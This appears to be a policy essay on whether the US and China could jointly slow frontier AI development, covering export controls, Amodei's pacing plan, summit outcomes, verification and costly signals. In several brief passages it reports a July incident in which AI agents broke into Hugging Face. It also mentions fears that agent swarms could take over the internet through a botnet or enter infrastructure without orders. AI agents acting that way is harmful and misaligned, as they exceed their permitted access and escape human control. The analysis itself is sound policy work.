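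Beijing refers to American ambitions most directly when Americans propose restraint. In September 2026 the foreign ministry called American appeals for a slowdown part of a Cold War playbook for holding back a rival, Mint reports. Chinese experts told the state-run Global Times that treating AI as a contest between the two countries could turn safety into a geopolitical dispute, according to Zee News. Ó hÉigeartaigh makes much the same criticism, but when a Chinese state newspaper publishes it, it also helps deflect pressure on Chinese companies.

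Trump and Beijing seem to have different slowdowns in mind. Trump fears that China would catch up, which could happen if an American law slowed only American companies. A joint agreement to slow down would not by itself let China overtake the United States, but it could keep China behind, which is what Beijing fears.

### China's draft export controls

China has also begun to restrict exports of its own AI technology. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports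 would get simpler licensing. Until a final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. The draft partly fits that aim, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for attackers and cut them off, which it cannot do once they have downloaded the weights. But the draft would also let China sell access to its best models while keeping the technology at home, much as American companies do with their closed models.

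If the rules lead Chinese companies to release fewer model weights, attackers will have fewer powerful tools that nobody can monitor. Foreign researchers will also find it harder to examine the best Chinese models, and American officials will have to rely more on China's published plans to guess how far its AI has advanced.

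## Whether China and the United States would slow down together

The argument for racing fails if the rival would also slow down. In 2026 the heads of leading American AI companies called for slower development, both governments responded, and Xi Jinping and President Trump met three times. They agreed in writing to talk about AI and to set up a channel for reporting accidents, but neither government has promised to slow down.

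### Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier

The most detailed proposal is *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Dario Amodei of Anthropic published on 12 September (Amodei, 2026). He gives two reasons for acting now. The first is that AI has improved much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. The second is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

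He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how advanced AI goes wrong. Now he expects that even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. Companies would keep training models, but they would take enough time to make each one safe and would let outsiders confirm it. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

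1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside experts the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because the law makes it hard for competitors to coordinate.
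3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In Amodei's plan to pace AI development, China is both a partner and a threat. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He wants limits on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers.

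The plan depends on China more than the order of its steps suggests. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but 80,000 Hours puts the American lead at about six and a half months. If democracies slow down only enough to use up that lead, they gain roughly half of his minimum. They could gain more time by widening the lead, which is one purpose of the chip controls, or by persuading China to slow down too. But the controls make China harder to persuade, because Beijing regards them as an attempt to hold it back.

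Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, but this was his one firm commitment, and it concerned the first step, which does not need China. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautions that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Many of the companies' staff had already gone further. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank.

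By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law with "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### Beijing's answer

China's foreign ministry dismissed the American appeals as "fearmongering" two days after the September essay. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, points out that China was also warning about AI at the time, in Chen Yixin's newly published article on six AI risks. Alberto quotes the state-run Global Times, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system".

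Amodei says openly that he wants to keep China behind, which is the motive Beijing objects to. A Chinese official who read only the passages on chips could reasonably conclude that safety was a pretext. But the objection is about who would benefit from a slowdown, not whether AI that improves itself is dangerous.

The priority in China's government offices and laboratories is to catch up. Mint reports that the people who build and regulate China's leading models do not think they have yet built the equivalent of a nuclear weapon, and will not slow down while America refines its own. This refusal might not be permanent, because Beijing would have less to lose from a joint slowdown once it had caught up. Waiting until then is risky, though, because in the basic race model the danger is greatest when the two sides are close.

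After Trump's visit to China in May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the Chinese and US governments would hold a dialogue on AI, and said they needed to work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*.

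### What the summits produced

China and the United States first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. A department head from the foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation, and officials from the State Department and the National Security Council led the American one. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) reports that the two sides compared their views on risks and that the Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions.

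The September 2026 talks involved much more senior people. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led them, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News. Both men also run the trade negotiations, and officials prepared the next round of AI talks, set for 27 November, through the same trade channels. This arrangement gives AI the attention of powerful officials, but it also means a tariff dispute could interrupt the work on safety.

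Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its wording on AI. The Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes AI as its seventh item. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The table compares the two sides' accounts of both meetings.

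| Subject | American account | Chinese account | In writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits (September) | Established; next exchange "by November 2026" | Agreed; next exchange in November 2026 | Both sides |
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | Agreed | Agreed | Both sides |
| Calling the technology "super intelligence" (September) | The leaders agreed to use the term | Not on the list, which uses "AI" throughout | American side only |
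| "Joint guardrails" (November) | Trump announced them to reporters on 20 November, without details | Xi called for coordination on safety risks, so that AI always stays under human control | Only Xi's general wording |
| Human control of military decisions (November) | Bessent described an agreement on television on 20 November | Not in the published account | Neither side |

The two governments' records match closely on the dialogue and the channel. The disagreement over a name is trivial, but it shows that one government can announce an agreement that the other leaves out of its own record. The September list also includes a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces, which would be useful whether or not AI caused the crisis.

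The incident channel is the most practical result. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an article in which the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure without orders. It is unclear how either government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A quick, believable explanation could prevent retaliation. But the investor Stephen Wu points out in the same report that the channel's value depends on what counts as an "incident" and who answers at each end. The published texts specify neither. A hotline also helps only after something has gone wrong, and it does not slow the development of more capable models.

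"President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails," Trump told reporters, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not say what they would cover or when officials would negotiate them. The Chinese account of his meeting with Xi, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), includes Xi's familiar call for human control of AI but does not mention guardrails. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese side also recorded a pledge of greater cooperation on AI and a plan to draft an "action plan" for stable relations. The White House had not released its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared shortly after the meeting.

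Bessent gave more detail about the military understanding, but his wording changed as he spoke. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that people should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, then spoke of "major military actions", and later of not launching a "major military operation" without a person. The first version would restrict a drone that picks its own targets, while the last would allow it as long as a general had ordered the operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, so neither army has a text to follow.

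Trump's other remarks suggest that the guardrails are not a decision to slow down. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led by at least a year (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports, though he also said people had to be careful with it. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP, in the preview The Straits Times carried, that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve talks. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

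### The United Nations and the Shanghai organisation

China would rather make AI rules in a larger group. In Geneva in 2024, its diplomats argued that the United Nations should be the main channel. In July 2026, China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, and Xi used the launch to oppose "overstretching" national security, a complaint he often makes about export controls. At the launch conference, China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

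Critics suspect that China's partnerships with other countries serve its influence more than restraint. Most of the partner countries do not build frontier models, so they have little development to slow down, but they can buy Chinese systems, adopt Chinese standards and support Beijing in United Nations votes. China also gives up little by proposing global rules while Washington refuses to join them. The timing adds to the suspicion, since Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times presented the partnerships as a sign that Beijing was gaining the upper hand and that Washington had asked for talks out of fear.

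The argument for including other countries is still good, and people with no stake in Chinese influence make it too. A pathogen or an escaped AI agent would not stop at the borders of the two countries that build the best models. In reply to Amodei, the Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes a UN process on how to verify the safety of frontier AI, with the most exposed countries helping to set standards for testing and reporting. It also proposes giving an international body the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. Beijing's enthusiasm for the UN would be more convincing if China offered to put its own models under such an authority.

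The Chinese approach to the bilateral talks is more specific than the speeches. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. It says the talks should cover what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, how to report incidents, and how to give more countries a voice. On reporting, the two governments should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report. These rules would oblige both governments to use the incident channel, which is further than either has gone in public.

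### Would China return the favour?

One argument against expecting China to slow down too is that it is behind the United States. If American companies alone stopped for six months, Chinese companies could nearly catch up without giving anything up. Beijing would then welcome the pause but have no reason to join it. Chinese companies might gain less than this suggests, because developers who learn from American models, including through the distillation that Amodei complains about, would have less to learn from. Nobody knows how much of China's progress depends on learning from American models.

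A joint slowdown could preserve the American lead or eventually remove it, depending on its terms. Suppose the United States is six months ahead. If both countries agreed to a speed limit that halved their pace, China would need a year to reach today's American level and would still be behind then. If they agreed instead on a ceiling that no model may exceed, the United States would reach it first and wait while China caught up. Amodei's outline includes speed limits. Beijing has more reason to accept a ceiling, but China has not specified a level for one in its published proposals.

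Optimists reply that Beijing will restrain AI for its own reasons and needs no reward from Washington to do so. An essay in The New York Times in November 2026 argued that Beijing will clamp down once AI threatens its control. The Party has the means, because it can close public services quickly and has already made companies give up business over AI companions.

The weakness of this argument is timing. The Party acts readily against dangers it can see, such as a chatbot that breaks political rules. It might not see the danger from a model inside a laboratory until it was too late to stop it. When Anthropic released Mythos, Beijing responded to the model's threatening capability by wanting the same capability for itself. A clampdown could also restrict only what the public may use and leave research untouched. It is reasonable to expect Beijing to act if it sees AI escaping control in China,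 but less reasonable to expect it to act early enough for Americans to rely on it.

Neither side's behaviour so far shows what it would do if it trusted the other. If the race is an assurance game, in which each side would slow down if it were confident that the other would too, Beijing's refusal of a slowdown on American terms does not prove that it would refuse a fair one it could verify. Trump says he will not slow down, but he has agreed in principle to guardrails and might also accept a fair slowdown he could verify.

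### Could each side check on the other?

Verifying a slowdown would mean checking at least three things: how much computing power a laboratory uses for training, what its unreleased models can do, and how much those models are doing to build their successors. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need a lot of electricity, but outsiders cannot tell what the chips are doing by looking at the building. The other two are harder to observe because they happen inside computers, and a company can keep a powerful model to itself for months.

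Amodei proposes embedding evaluators in American companies, and in principle this could also work across borders. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. But a model's weights are harder to monitor than missiles, which are large and have to leave through a gate, because anyone with access can copy the weights onto a few disks. An inspector who knows enough to judge a training run may also learn how to repeat it. After the September summit, Trump said he was "not looking to open it up" while America led, according to CBS News. Chinese laboratories also have secrets to protect.

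IFP suggests that Washington start with preparation, using its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid advances in AI and to get verification measures ready, while national AI institutes develop the technical skills. This would commit neither country to a slowdown, but it would let them start one sooner if both later wanted to. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. If they do, each will at least learn what the other considers a dangerous result.

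On present evidence, inspectors could not confidently verify limits on secret software research, but they may be able to verify limits on very large training runs. An agreement could begin with training runs and leave software research until inspectors have better tools.

### Signals that would be hard to fake

Speeches about human control cost almost nothing, so a government that intends to race can make them as easily as one that doesn't. A costly signal is a step that such a government would be unwilling to take. Several possible ones would be visible from outside:

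- **Reporting an accident at home.** Either government could use the incident channel to report a serious failure at one of its own laboratories before the other found out. This would reveal a weakness to a rival. It would be an especially large step for China, whose companies report such incidents to the authorities and not to the public.
- **Holding back a leading model.** A Chinese regulator could delay a model that matches the best American ones because it failed a test for loss of control. Washington could do the same to an American company, and accept a smaller lead.
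- **Admitting inspectors.** Beijing could let foreign evaluators into a state-backed laboratory, or Washington could let Chinese ones see part of an American company's testing.
- **Passing a binding limit.** Congress could enact speed limits before China agreed to any. Beijing could put a ceiling on training into law, with penalties.
- **Signing a military text.** The two governments could write down which decisions a person has to approve. The cost would depend on the wording, because a rule about "major" operations alone would leave both armies free to buy nearly everything they want.
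- **Trading chips for access.** Washington could offer to relax some export controls in return for inspections, which would test whether Beijing wants the chips more than the secrecy.

A step does not signal restraint just because it requires a sacrifice. China slowed its own developers when it limited imports of Nvidia chips, but it did so to protect Chinese chip makers. The government's stated reason also matters, as does whether the step would make sense without any concern for safety. Anthropic's embedded evaluators come closest to meeting this test so far, but they were a company's decision, which binds neither government. The recent US signal that required the greatest sacrifice was the opposite of restraint: on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again.
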